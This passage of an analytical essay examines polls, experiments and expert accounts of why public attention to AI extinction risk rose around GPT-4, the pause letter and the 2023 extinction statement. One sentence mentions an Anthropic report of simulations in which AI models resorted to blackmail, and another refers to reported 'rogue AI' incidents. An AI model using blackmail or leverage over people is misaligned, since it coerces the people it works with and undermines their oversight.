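| December 2025–2026 | 24% to 34% | +10 | ±7.2 | None of the four |

The first rise, from 7% to 12%, may not be real. Counts of 22 and 35 people would also round to those percentages, and the difference between them would fall within the margin of error. If the rise was real, the Bing chatbot, GPT-4, the pause letter or ChatGPT (with a delay) could have caused it, since all four came out between the two polls or just before the first.

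The polls were too small to show whether the May warnings affected awareness differently from the events up to April 2023. Only the first change exceeds its margin of error, but the two changes differ by just two points, and the margin on that difference is almost nine. The Observatory would have needed about 1,000 people in each poll to distinguish a rise from 12% to 15% from chance.

The second interval is also a year long. By April 2024, more than ten months had passed since the extinction statement, and many people could have named AI in June 2023 but forgotten about it by the following spring.

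Otto, who reported the December 2025 reading for the Observatory, calls the method a rough measurement because some participants plainly do not take the questions seriously and others contradict themselves. If careless answers are equally common in each poll, they distort the trend less than the level in any one poll.

Both later rises are well beyond what chance would explain, and they are larger than any change the series recorded around the events of 2023. The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and a summer of heavily reported "rogue AI" incidents may have caused the latest one. The series has no readings between December 2025 and the 2026 poll, so the polls support this explanation no better than they support the usual accounts of 2023.

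Awareness also seems to have risen while prompted concern fell. The share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction doubled from April 2023 to December 2025. YouGov's figure for prompted concern fell ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024 and had only partly recovered by June 2025. The samples differ, but the results are consistent with more people having AI in mind as a possible cause of extinction without more of them being alarmed when a pollster mentioned it.

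### Large rises over long intervals

The most striking rise in any poll of the period was in Britain, where YouGov asked people to choose up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. The share who chose robots or AI went from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in June 2023. YouGov (2023) described the increase as sudden and referred to the extinction statement.

Sampling error can't explain a ten-point rise, because the margin would be about five points even with only 300 people in each poll. Britons hadn't become gloomier in general either, since AI was the only cause on the list that gained. But the last two polls were almost 16 months apart, and ChatGPT and all four events of spring 2023 came between them. The increase looks sudden because nobody had asked in between. YouGov would have recorded the same 7% and 17% if the share had climbed by two points every three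 months, or jumped by ten when ChatGPT came out.

The same survey shows that the change was narrow. Britons ranked AI higher among the possible causes of human extinction, but they were no more likely than a year earlier to expect extinction in their lifetime (9% to 11%). YouGov had also recently found that only 17% of Britons first associated AI with an apocalypse, while 52% thought of everyday matters such as jobs.

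The British figures can't be combined with the Existential Risk Observatory's, because choosing AI from a list is easier than thinking of it unaided. The number of choices also matters. When Rethink Priorities let Americans pick only one cause from a short list in April 2023, 4% chose AI. When YouGov asked Americans the British question in August 2025, 16% chose AI, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). There is no American result for that question from 2023, so the share may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after a new series of warnings.

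Other repeated questions have the same problem.

| Question | Readings | Change in points | Events between the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britons choosing robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction | 7% (February 2022), 17% (June 2023) | +10 | ChatGPT and all four |
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December 2022), 52% (31 July–6 August 2023) | +14 | All four |
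| Americans who think AI may harm future generations | 69.2% (November–December 2021), 74.7% (April–May 2023) | +5.5 | ChatGPT, GPT-4, pause letter; for some respondents also Hinton |
| Americans worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44% (2015), 55% (January 2023) | +11 | ChatGPT, none of the four |
| Americans who think AI-generated text is bad for society | 36% (January 2023), 34% (May 2023) | −2 | GPT-4, pause letter, Hinton, Altman's testimony |

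The second row comes from Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), a survey of 11,201 people drawn at random from residential addresses. It is the strongest evidence that American opinion changed at all in those months. The figure had risen only from 37% in 2021 to 38% in December 2022. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, which covers chatbots in schools and automated hiring more obviously than extinction. Jobs remain a large part of people's concern. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024.

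The other polls might help narrow down when Pew's 14-point increase occurred. YouGov's measure of concern did not rise between April and November 2023, and Rethink Priorities' measure of worry barely rose between April and June. If the answers to all three questions moved together, most of Pew's increase must have come before mid-April, which would leave the early chatbots, GPT-4 and the pause letter as possible causes. That is a reasonable guess, but it would be wrong if the news of May to July made people uneasy about AI at work and in schools without making them more afraid of extinction.

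The third row is from Anthis and colleagues, who polled 1,232 Americans in late 2021 and 1,169 in April and May 2023. The share who thought AI might harm them personally rose the most, from 50.7% to 58.7%. If fear of extinction had been spreading, the share who thought AI might harm future generations would presumably have risen at least as much. The result fits better with growing concern about nearer dangers, such as fraud or losing a job.

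According to AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, a Monmouth University poll in January 2023 found that 55% of Americans thought AI could eventually threaten human existence, up from 44% in 2015. Neither GPT-4 nor any of the three warnings can have caused this rise, because it came before them. Most Americans already agreed that the danger was real when a pollster raised it, so the warnings that spring told many people something they were inclined to believe.

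Some opinions of AI also became more favourable. In the last row, from YouGov polls on AI Impacts' list, the share of Americans who thought AI-generated text was good for society rose from 13% to 19% between January and May, while the share who thought it bad hardly changed. Three of the four events happened in those months. People may have been getting used to AI text generators while scientists warned about later systems.

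### The two weeks between GPT-4 and the letter

To separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of the pause letter, a pollster would have had to ask the same question before 14 March, between 14 and 28 March, and again in early April. At least four American polls fall in or around the middle period.

- Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 123 Internet Topline* (2023) covers 10,701 adults interviewed on 13–19 March, starting the day before the release. Its published questions concern only whether people had heard of ChatGPT, what they had used it for and how useful they had found it.
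- Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* (2023) covers 1,327 adults interviewed on 20–23 March. Marist asked about trust, schoolwork and jobs, but not about extinction.
- Kacholia, in *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI*, describes a poll of likely voters by the campaigning research group Data for Progress, which AI Impacts dates to 24 March. In it 56% wanted the country to slow down progress in AI.
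- Public First (2023) asked 2,052 adults about the dangers of AI, and AI Impacts gives the date as 19 March. Public First's own tables leave the interview dates blank, so some people may have answered before GPT-4 came out.

Only Public First asked about catastrophe. In its poll, 56% of Americans were worried about AI, which ranked sixth of seven dangers, and 28% saw a real risk that AI could lead to a breakdown of civilisation, the lowest share for any of the seven. These are the best figures available for American opinion between GPT-4's release and the letter. But there is no matching poll from February or April, so they can't show whether the release had raised concern or whether the letter raised it further.

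These polls show that few people could have been alarmed by using GPT-4 themselves. In Pew Research Center's survey, 42% of adults had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT. Marist found that 15% had an account. Two weeks later, Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) found that 67% had not used any AI application in the past month. Most Americans who reacted to GPT-4 that spring must have reacted to what they read or heard about it.

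The first polls after the letter are also hard to interpret because they told respondents about it. YouGov described the letter on 3 April, and Morning Consult, interviewing on 3–6 April, mentioned Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and their call for a pause before asking about existential threats. Some respondents presumably learned of the letter from the pollster. Their answers would show how people respond to hearing a warning, which is easier to study in an experiment, rather than how far news of the letter had spread on its own.

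The polling company Ipsos asked Americans one question before the release and again after the letter but before Hinton's departure, though it was about employment. The question was whether the government should act to prevent job losses from AI. In a report published on 9 March, 64% agreed and 19% disagreed. On 26 April, 63% agreed and 26% disagreed, according to AI Impacts. More people had formed an opinion by then, and most of the newly decided seem to have opposed intervention. On this question, the release and the letter together did not increase support for government action.

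Polls can't separate the effects of GPT-4's release and the letter on the early rise in awareness of extinction risk from AI. The share of respondents naming AI as an extinction risk in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys rose from 7% in December to 12% in April, but both events fell between those surveys. That whole rise might be due to the release, the letter, or a chatbot that had frightened respondents in February. YouGov's series begins after both the release and the letter.

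## Experiments on whether reading a warning changes opinion

Polls can show whether public opinion changed, but not whether a warning can change its readers' minds. To test that, researchers have to choose at random who sees the warning. Readers and non-readers are then alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the warning or from chance. Without random assignment, readers might be more worried because worried people read more about AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which compared opinion in 2024 and 2025, left the question of whether media exposure changes views of AI to later studies.

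### Five headlines about catastrophe

The largest experiments are in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific and preregistered their hypotheses. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

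One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines, which were based on real ones, in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

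The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. A rise of 0.28 would result if 28 in every 100 people moved up by one point and the rest stayed where they were.

The June experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31, or about 3% of the scale's length. The rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale was 6% of its length. The result on the longer scale is also no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjust for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69, and with that many tests, three or four would typically look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Both results on the five-point scale remain significant after the adjustment, so the effect is probably real but small.

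It is also not quite an effect on concern, because the question was how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes, and someone can think AI could end humanity without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after the first experiment and added a separate question about what would happen within ten years, but their clearest result is still the one about capability.

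The researchers wanted to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, which was also the question in the 2023 analysis of Google searches. They found no consistent sign that it does. In February, headlines about catastrophe even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, but the June experiment did not confirm this. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

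*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar ranking from a survey that asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling of 18 messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers were campaigners who argue for focusing on nearer harms. Their method also only compares messages with each other, so a message could come last and still make people more worried.

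Hoes and Gilardi's figures may understate the effect of a warning in spring 2023. By 2024 many people in the control group must have come across the extinction statement or something like it, which would narrow the gap between the groups. The figures may also overstate the effect, because few people in 2023 read five alarming headlines in a row and then immediately answered questions about them.

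### Real news items from that spring

In its first study, which Otto (2023) describes in *Paper Summary*, the Existential Risk Observatory questioned 500 Americans and Dutch people before and after they each read or watched one real article or video. These included warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

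In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items, most from that spring. Fifty people saw each item. The second column of the table shows the share who, after seeing the item, added AI to their list of likely causes of extinction or ranked it higher.

| News item | AI added or ranked higher | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk, in points | Rise in average concern, 0–10 scale |
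|---|---|---|---|
| CNN: Stuart Russell on the case for a pause | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC: the psychologist Gary Marcus on the case for a pause | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist: how to stop AI "going rogue" | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| Time: Yudkowsky's essay | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time: an essay by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Between 30% and 48% | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article: Hinton on AI wiping out humanity | About 30% | 4 | 0.9 |
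| Fox News video: the White House's response to concerns | About 30% | 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust. Among participants who saw an item from CNN, CNBC, The Economist or Time, over 80% expressed some trust in that outlet, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. But with 50 people per item, two shares must differ by about 19 points to be distinguishable from chance, so most of the ranking in the second column could be luck. The Fox items also differed from the others in speaker and argument. The weak result for the Hinton article, which predates his departure from Google, is therefore little evidence of how persuasive he is.

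The two studies give a rough test of whether GPT-4 made people more receptive to warnings. The Observatory ran the first in December 2022, after ChatGPT's launch but before GPT-4's, and the average estimate rose by 6.8 points. In the second, in April 2023, the seven items raised estimates by 7 to 8 points on average. The difference would probably be larger if GPT-4 had made warnings much more convincing, but this is weak evidence because the studies used different items and participants of different nationalities.

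### What a missing control group can hide

Neither of the Observatory's studies had a control group. People who have just read an article about AI will have AI in mind when asked what could end humanity, even if the article did not persuade them. Some will also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. A control group that read an innocuous article about AI would show how much of the rise comes from these effects.

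Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes readers' views. They found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change views at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet, which included excerpts from the New York Times article on Hinton's departure. The final analysis covered 815 people, 97 of whom had read that packet.

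Before and after reading, participants rated how far they agreed with statements about humans losing control of AI. The statements after the reading were more extreme, such as that humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off, so a fall in agreement didn't necessarily mean that people were less worried. On a five-point scale, agreement fell by 0.14 points in the Doomsday group and by 0.29 to 0.75 points among people who read neutral texts, depending on the text. Compared with the neutral readers, the Doomsday readers had become more worried.

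Participants answered the same question about AI's overall effect on society both times. The Doomsday group's rating fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, while ratings in the other groups rose by 0.05 to 0.13. The packet therefore made people's view of AI about half a point more negative. This is a larger change than Hoes and Gilardi found, but they asked a different question, and these participants had read several pages closely enough to pass a comprehension test.

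How much the Hinton article contributed is unknown, because everyone in the group also read excerpts from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks and from a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Either the expert's warning or the evidence of what AI systems do could have changed readers' minds.

### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people at Harvard heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes, talked for about 35 more with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%.

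The jump in the median looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up, 60–80%, while the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose before and after answers could be matched, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even before the talk, their median estimate was far above the 15% that Americans gave in June 2023, although the questions differed. The Harvard survey told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. People who come to hear an argument may be unusually open to it, and some may have given a higher number to be polite. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If the talk impressed them less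 than it did the rest, the true average change was smaller than the measured one.

The breakdown by prior knowledge is more useful. Estimates rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, and by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The groups are small, but the results fit the idea that an argument mostly persuades people the first time they hear it.

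### Warnings compared with demonstrations

No published study of extinction risk seems to have compared elite endorsements with capability releases directly, by showing some people a warning and others a new system's abilities. The closest experiments vary the text that people read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a neutral magazine article. Since each author makes a different argument, a difference between the groups could be due to the author or to the argument. An experiment could isolate the effect of the author's standing by attaching different names to the same text.

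In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources people trusted on AI safety included university and nonprofit researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one person in five trusted nobody. People who knew more about what AI could currently do were more likely to recognise its risks and support stronger regulation. This may be because seeing what a system can do alarms people even without an expert warning, or because people who were already alarmed made more effort to learn what AI could do.

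A better experiment would have four groups. One would watch a demonstration of a powerful new model, another would read a scientist's warning, a third would do both, and the fourth would do neither. If the third group's concern rose by more than the first two groups' increases combined, either the demonstration or the warning would have made the other more persuasive. Researchers could have done this with GPT-4 in March 2023. They could still do it with a new model, but participants would now have years of experience with chatbots.

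### Why the polls could stay flat

Warnings can affect readers even when national polls hardly move, as they hardly did between April and June 2023. A warning may reach only a minority of adults. Its effect may fade before the pollster calls, or most of the people it reaches may have heard something similar already. Put together, these give

change in the national average = R × N × E × 2^(−d/h)

where R is the share of adults the warning reaches, N is the share of those people who have not heard a similar warning before, and E is its average effect on them. The last term is the share of the effect left after d days with a half-life of h days. People who have heard a similar warning are assumed not to react at all.

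For E, we can use the 0.28 points from Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with an AI model about a political issue remained a month later. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion each day, its half-life is 20 to 24 days. The effect of reading a news story may fade faster, so a half-life of 21 days is a rough guess.

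If the extinction statement reached 30% of adults and half of them had not heard a similar warning, the national average in a poll three days later would have risen by 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.91, or about 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

Rethink Priorities polled Americans three to four days after the statement. If the five possible answers are scored from 1 to 5, average worry rose by 0.06 points, from 2.11 in April to 2.17 in June. Chance could produce a change of 0.05 or more, so a rise of 0.04 could easily have gone undetected. The measured rise is close to what the formula gives, but this may be a coincidence, because the experiment's question was about AI's capabilities and the poll's was about everyday worry.

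If the statement had instead reached 80% of adults, and none of them had heard such a warning before, the average would have risen by 0.20 points, which Rethink Priorities would very probably have detected. The flat result is therefore evidence that the statement didn't both reach nearly everyone and move them as much as the headlines moved Hoes and Gilardi's participants, but the statement could still have moved a minority.

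Earlier exposure matters especially here because the first of the two polls came after the pause letter. The April figure already included anyone the letter had alarmed, and if people react mainly to the first warning they hear, the extinction statement could add little to those people's concern.

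## Whether GPT-4 caused the warnings

Many of the experts who warned the public in 2023 were reacting to new AI systems. If GPT-4 led them to speak, and their warnings then drew attention to AI risk, both the release and the warnings caused that attention. Statisticians call this *mediation*, where one event affects an outcome partly by causing a second event, the mediator, which also affects the outcome.

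Suppose that news about GPT-4 as a product added 40 points to public attention, and that an open letter from experts would add 50. Suppose the chance of such a letter that spring was 80% with GPT-4 and 20% without it. On average, attention then rises by 40 + 0.8 × 50 = 80 points with the release and by 0.2 × 50 = 10 points without it, so the release's total effect is 70 points. Of these, 40 come directly from the product news and 30 come through the letter, which the release made 60 percentage points more likely (0.6 × 50 = 30).

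In a spring with both the release and the letter, attention rises by 90 points. The release's total effect and the letter's effect add up to 120, because the 30 points that the release added through the letter count towards both. It can therefore be true that the release caused most of the rise and that the letter caused more than half of it.

The division is less clear if GPT-4 also made people more receptive to the letter. Suppose the letter adds 50 points after GPT-4 but would have added only 20 without it. The release's total effect is then 80 − 4 = 76 points. The part that runs through the letter is 0.6 × 50 = 30 points using the letter's effect after GPT-4, or 0.6 × 20 = 12 points using its effect without GPT-4. Both calculations are valid, so even perfect records of attention would not give a single answer.

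ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot had already raised public attention and alarmed some experts, so a researcher who ignored them would attribute their effects to GPT-4 or the letter. The best evidence on whether GPT-4 prompted the warnings is the experts' own accounts of when and why they changed their minds.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter asked for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", so its final text almost certainly dates from after the model's release. But the institute may have been planning a letter anyway and used the newest model as the threshold. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) says that the institute approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. The letter became public only 15 days after GPT-4's release, so either "weeks" means two at most, or the institute began looking for support before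 the release and GPT-4 affected only the wording.

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories of the letter to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi disagreed with almost every line. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

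The signatories added their names because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Their own worries included convincing falsehoods, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (a method by which software learns from rewards), complained that AI companies ignored ordinary engineering practice. He said a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge wouldn't just build one and let the public try it.

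Everyone who replied objected to the speed of AI development, which suggests they were reacting to the whole series of products since ChatGPT, of which GPT-4 was the latest. The study can't show how much GPT-4 contributed, because its questionnaires didn't include a question about whether people would have signed the letter if GPT-4 had not been released. Only about a quarter of those contacted took part, and they did so after the letter had become famous, when "I wanted to draw attention" was an easy reason to give.

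Yoshua Bengio gives a more detailed account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI, understanding the argument, and carrying on with his research as before. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

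An expert's warning was not enough to change Bengio's course in 2019, but new systems later made the same argument seem urgent to him. ChatGPT began the change and GPT-4 added to it. *Time* describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and says he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Soon after signing the pause letter, he wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, because he had not expected AI to advance so quickly. He might have signed a similar letter that spring even if OpenAI had delayed GPT-4.

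### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton had begun to change his mind before GPT-4 came out. According to Lifeboat Foundation (2023), the American broadcaster CBS interviewed him on 1 March, 13 days before the release. He already thought it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. He had also cut his estimate of the time until general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 years or less.

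Lazarus asked Hinton what had changed, and he named PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny (*The godfather of AI*, 2023). Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, eleven months before GPT-4. The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023) reports that Hinton also grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT.

Hinton's other main reason does not depend on any one product. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he explained that 10,000 copies of a neural network can each train on different data and share what they learn with all the others. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. He said this advantage made him feel he had to speak out.

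GPT-4 may have strengthened Hinton's concern. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that by early May he was telling a conference that models like GPT-4 were starting to do commonsense reasoning. He also told Lazarus that there was "a significant chance" of AI wiping out humanity, which is stronger than "not inconceivable". But by then he had left Google, and he admitted to Lazarus that he had censored himself as an employee. He may have become more worried, more willing to say so, or both.

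GPT-4 is also a poor explanation for when he left. He told Lazarus that at 75 he was finding technical work harder, and that people would be more likely to believe his praise of Google if he no longer worked there.

Public attention also helped to produce Hinton's warnings. According to the description of the CBS interview, he was interviewed as chatbots like ChatGPT were bringing his work to widespread attention. In his case, a release came first, then attention, then a warning, then more attention. An analysis that allows warnings to affect attention but not the reverse would get this wrong.

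In Platformer's *Why I'm having trouble covering AI*, published the week after Hinton's departure, the journalist Casey Newton announced that he had added a paragraph to his newsletter's "About" page saying that AI poses "serious and potentially existential risks". He cited recent conversations with AI safety researchers as well as Hinton's warning, and he was about to cover a large Google product launch, so the change can't be attributed to Hinton's warning alone.

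Hinton shared much of the pause letter's alarm but opposed a pause. Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, quotes him calling it "utterly unrealistic", since China would not stop if America did. He wanted companies to keep developing AI but put comparable resources into making it safe. He objected mainly because he thought stopping was infeasible. He told WNYC Studios that it was not unreasonable to think people would be better off without the technology. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports that he later joined Bengio in signing a call to ban the development of superintelligence.

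### The extinction statement

The extinction statement is the hardest warning to connect to GPT-4. It mentions no AI system and came out eleven weeks after the model's release. Its signatories included Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who both knew what GPT-4 could do before the public did, so the launch on 14 March can't have alarmed them by revealing the model's abilities. The launch could have made them more willing to sign by turning AI risk into a subject of public debate. In that case, attention was again a cause of the warning.

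The connection is clearer for Bengio and Hinton, because both had said that recent models changed their minds. But those models included ChatGPT and PaLM, so both men might have signed the Center for AI Safety's statement even without GPT-4.

### Whether the experts copied one another

The table shows what some of the best-known people in the field did with each document.

| Person | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
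|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed |
| Andrew Barto | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed |
| Sam Altman | Did not sign, and criticised it | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Not among the notable signatories that the Center listed |
| Yann LeCun | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Bengio, Russell and Barto were not new names on the second list, though their signing again may still have impressed the public. Hinton and Altman are more informative. If they had simply been following other experts, they could have signed the famous March letter, which had over a thousand names. They signed only when a text left out the call for a pause. Sutskever seems to have made the same distinction between the danger and the remedy. Hinton told Lazarus that Sutskever was quite concerned but did not think OpenAI would solve the problems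 by stopping its research.

This evidence is not conclusive. Hinton still worked for Google in March, and according to Fortune (2023) he felt unable to discuss AI safety freely while Google paid him. By late May, so many respected people had spoken out that some of the new signatories could have been following them.

The interviews with signatories of the pause letter are better evidence against copying. Vardi and Baeza-Yates used the letter to publicise their own opinions, whereas people in an informational cascade set theirs aside. Baeza-Yates did consider who else had signed, but because he expected the main signatories to give the letter public impact. Their signatures made his own more useful without changing his view of the danger, which is closer to a threshold model than to a cascade.

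The letter's early signers therefore probably used more independent judgement than people in a cascade would. But much of that judgement was about misinformation, jobs and careless engineering, so a reader who took the names as a thousand independent warnings about extinction would have misunderstood many of them.

The experts influenced one another through arguments. Bengio says Hinton's talk at Cambridge in May explained why AI that matched human intelligence would soon exceed it. Hinton called himself a "latecomer" to worrying about risks that others had discussed much more. Learning from an argument differs from copying a conclusion because the listener can check the argument and reject it if the reasoning is bad.

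#### Copying and fear of speaking

People may also have signed because it had become safer to say what they already thought. The Center for AI Safety said experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that its statement was partly meant to make this easier by being short and carrying many names. A list of signatures grows in much the same way whether people are copying others or losing their fear, but copying adds little evidence, while people who lose their fear reveal a judgement they had already formed and kept quiet about.

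Hinton's account of self-censorship partly fits the second explanation, although he had also recently changed his mind. Bengio's account does not fit it well, because he describes a real change of belief over the winter and spring.

Anonymous surveys of the same experts before and after the pause letter could distinguish the two explanations. If private worry stayed level while more experts signed publicly, the signatories had mostly lost their fear of speaking. If private worry rose after a well-known colleague signed, even among experts who had learned nothing new about the models, they were probably copying that colleague.

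### Funded campaigns

Some critics, including the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, think advocacy groups manufactured the wave of warnings. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she writes that organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on groups and research concerned with existential risk from AI. By her figures, one of these funders, Open Philanthropy, supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds. In her view, the two open letters filled opinion pages with doomsday theories, which lobbyists then took to politicians.

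The money plausibly explains how the warnings became so well organised. Within 15 days of GPT-4's release, a small institute had written the letter, contacted hundreds of experts and dealt with the press. Without such availability entrepreneurs, researchers might have been just as worried but given newspapers no specific event to report.

Funding explains the timing less well, because if money had flowed since 2014, something else must have changed in early 2023. In her own chronology, Weiss-Blatt places the turning point in February, when the New York Times published Kevin Roose's disturbing conversation with the Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer called it one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. By her account, the chatbot and Roose's article had started the panic weeks before either open letter.

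She also acknowledges that many people who signed the pause letter did not believe in an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. This agrees with Struckman and Kupiec's findings and weakens the idea that the funded groups had converted these signatories. When Bengio signed, he said he disagreed with much of what "longtermists", who give great weight to the distant future, had written about existential risk. Campaigners could still have used these people's names to spread a message that most of them did not share, which may be the most damaging version of Weiss-Blatt's argument.

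The effect of the funding may have depended on the release, and vice versa. Suppose that a funded group has a 10% chance of organising a widely reported letter in an ordinary spring and an 80% chance after a striking release, while unfunded experts have a 5% and a 20% chance. The release then adds 70 percentage points with funding and 15 without it. Funding adds 60 points after a release but only 5 in an ordinary spring. On these invented figures, a critic who credits the funding for the letter and a signatory who credits the release would both be partly right.

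### Commercial reasons to warn

Another suspicion is that the extinction statement served as publicity for the companies whose heads signed it, since a warning that a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Newton mentions the journalist Max Read's argument that such warnings end up "hyping up the companies" that build the technology.

The pattern of signatures fits this to some extent, since Altman criticised a letter that would have restricted his company and signed a statement that would not. But commercial interest can lead companies to different choices. Meta was also selling itself as an AI company, and none of its leaders signed. Bengio suspected a different motive. He argued that less cautious firms had gained an advantage since ChatGPT, so many people in the industry were probably hoping for regulation that would bind their competitors too. Peter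 Reiner, a psychiatry professor who signed the pause letter, similarly thought that it gave companies an excuse to be careful.

Neither motive explains the academics' warnings. Joshua Rothman, who profiled Hinton for the New Yorker, told WNYC Studios that Hinton had no real financial stake in AI, unlike Altman. His interviewer pointed out that Hinton had sold a company to Google, and Rothman confirmed that the price was $44 million. The sale gave Hinton a reason to be grateful to Google, and he did defend its conduct, but he had no obvious reason to frighten people about its products.

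A company head can both believe a warning and profit from it, so proof of a commercial motive would not show that the fear was fake. It also would not show whether the warning drew attention, because insincere warnings can get press coverage too.

### How to tell promotion from shared alarm

Dated drafts and invitations would help most in establishing whether GPT-4 caused the warnings. If the Future of Life Institute had a nearly complete letter in February and added a mention of GPT-4 in March, the release changed the wording and perhaps the number of signatures, but did not cause the letter. If the first draft was written in the days after 14 March, GPT-4 is much more likely to have caused it. Grant records could show whether either organisation received new money for a campaign shortly before its warning.

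Researchers could also compare experts whom the organisers contacted with similar experts whom they did not. Suppose 30 of every 100 contacted experts warned the public that spring. If 25 of every 100 uncontacted experts also did, most of the warnings did not depend on the campaign, but if only three did, the campaign probably produced most of them. Researchers would have to match the experts on what they had said about AI before 2023, because organisers tend to approach people who already seem worried.

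Counting only public warnings would miss experts who became alarmed but never spoke to a journalist, though their lectures, papers and forecasts might show the change. If experts in many countries, including those with no connection to the campaigning groups, shortened their estimates of the time to human-level AI in the weeks after 14 March, GPT-4 would be the likely reason. ChatGPT would be the likely reason if they had done so in December and January. Bengio and Hinton had both started to change their minds by early March, which suggests the earlier systems were the cause, but they are only two people, and journalists sought them out because they were famous and alarmed.

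## Why similar warnings in other years drew more or less attention

Bengio and Hinton became alarmed after seeing what new systems could do, but famous people had given much the same warning years before such systems existed. If a warning from respected people were enough to draw attention, earlier and later warnings should have drawn about as much as the ones in 2023.

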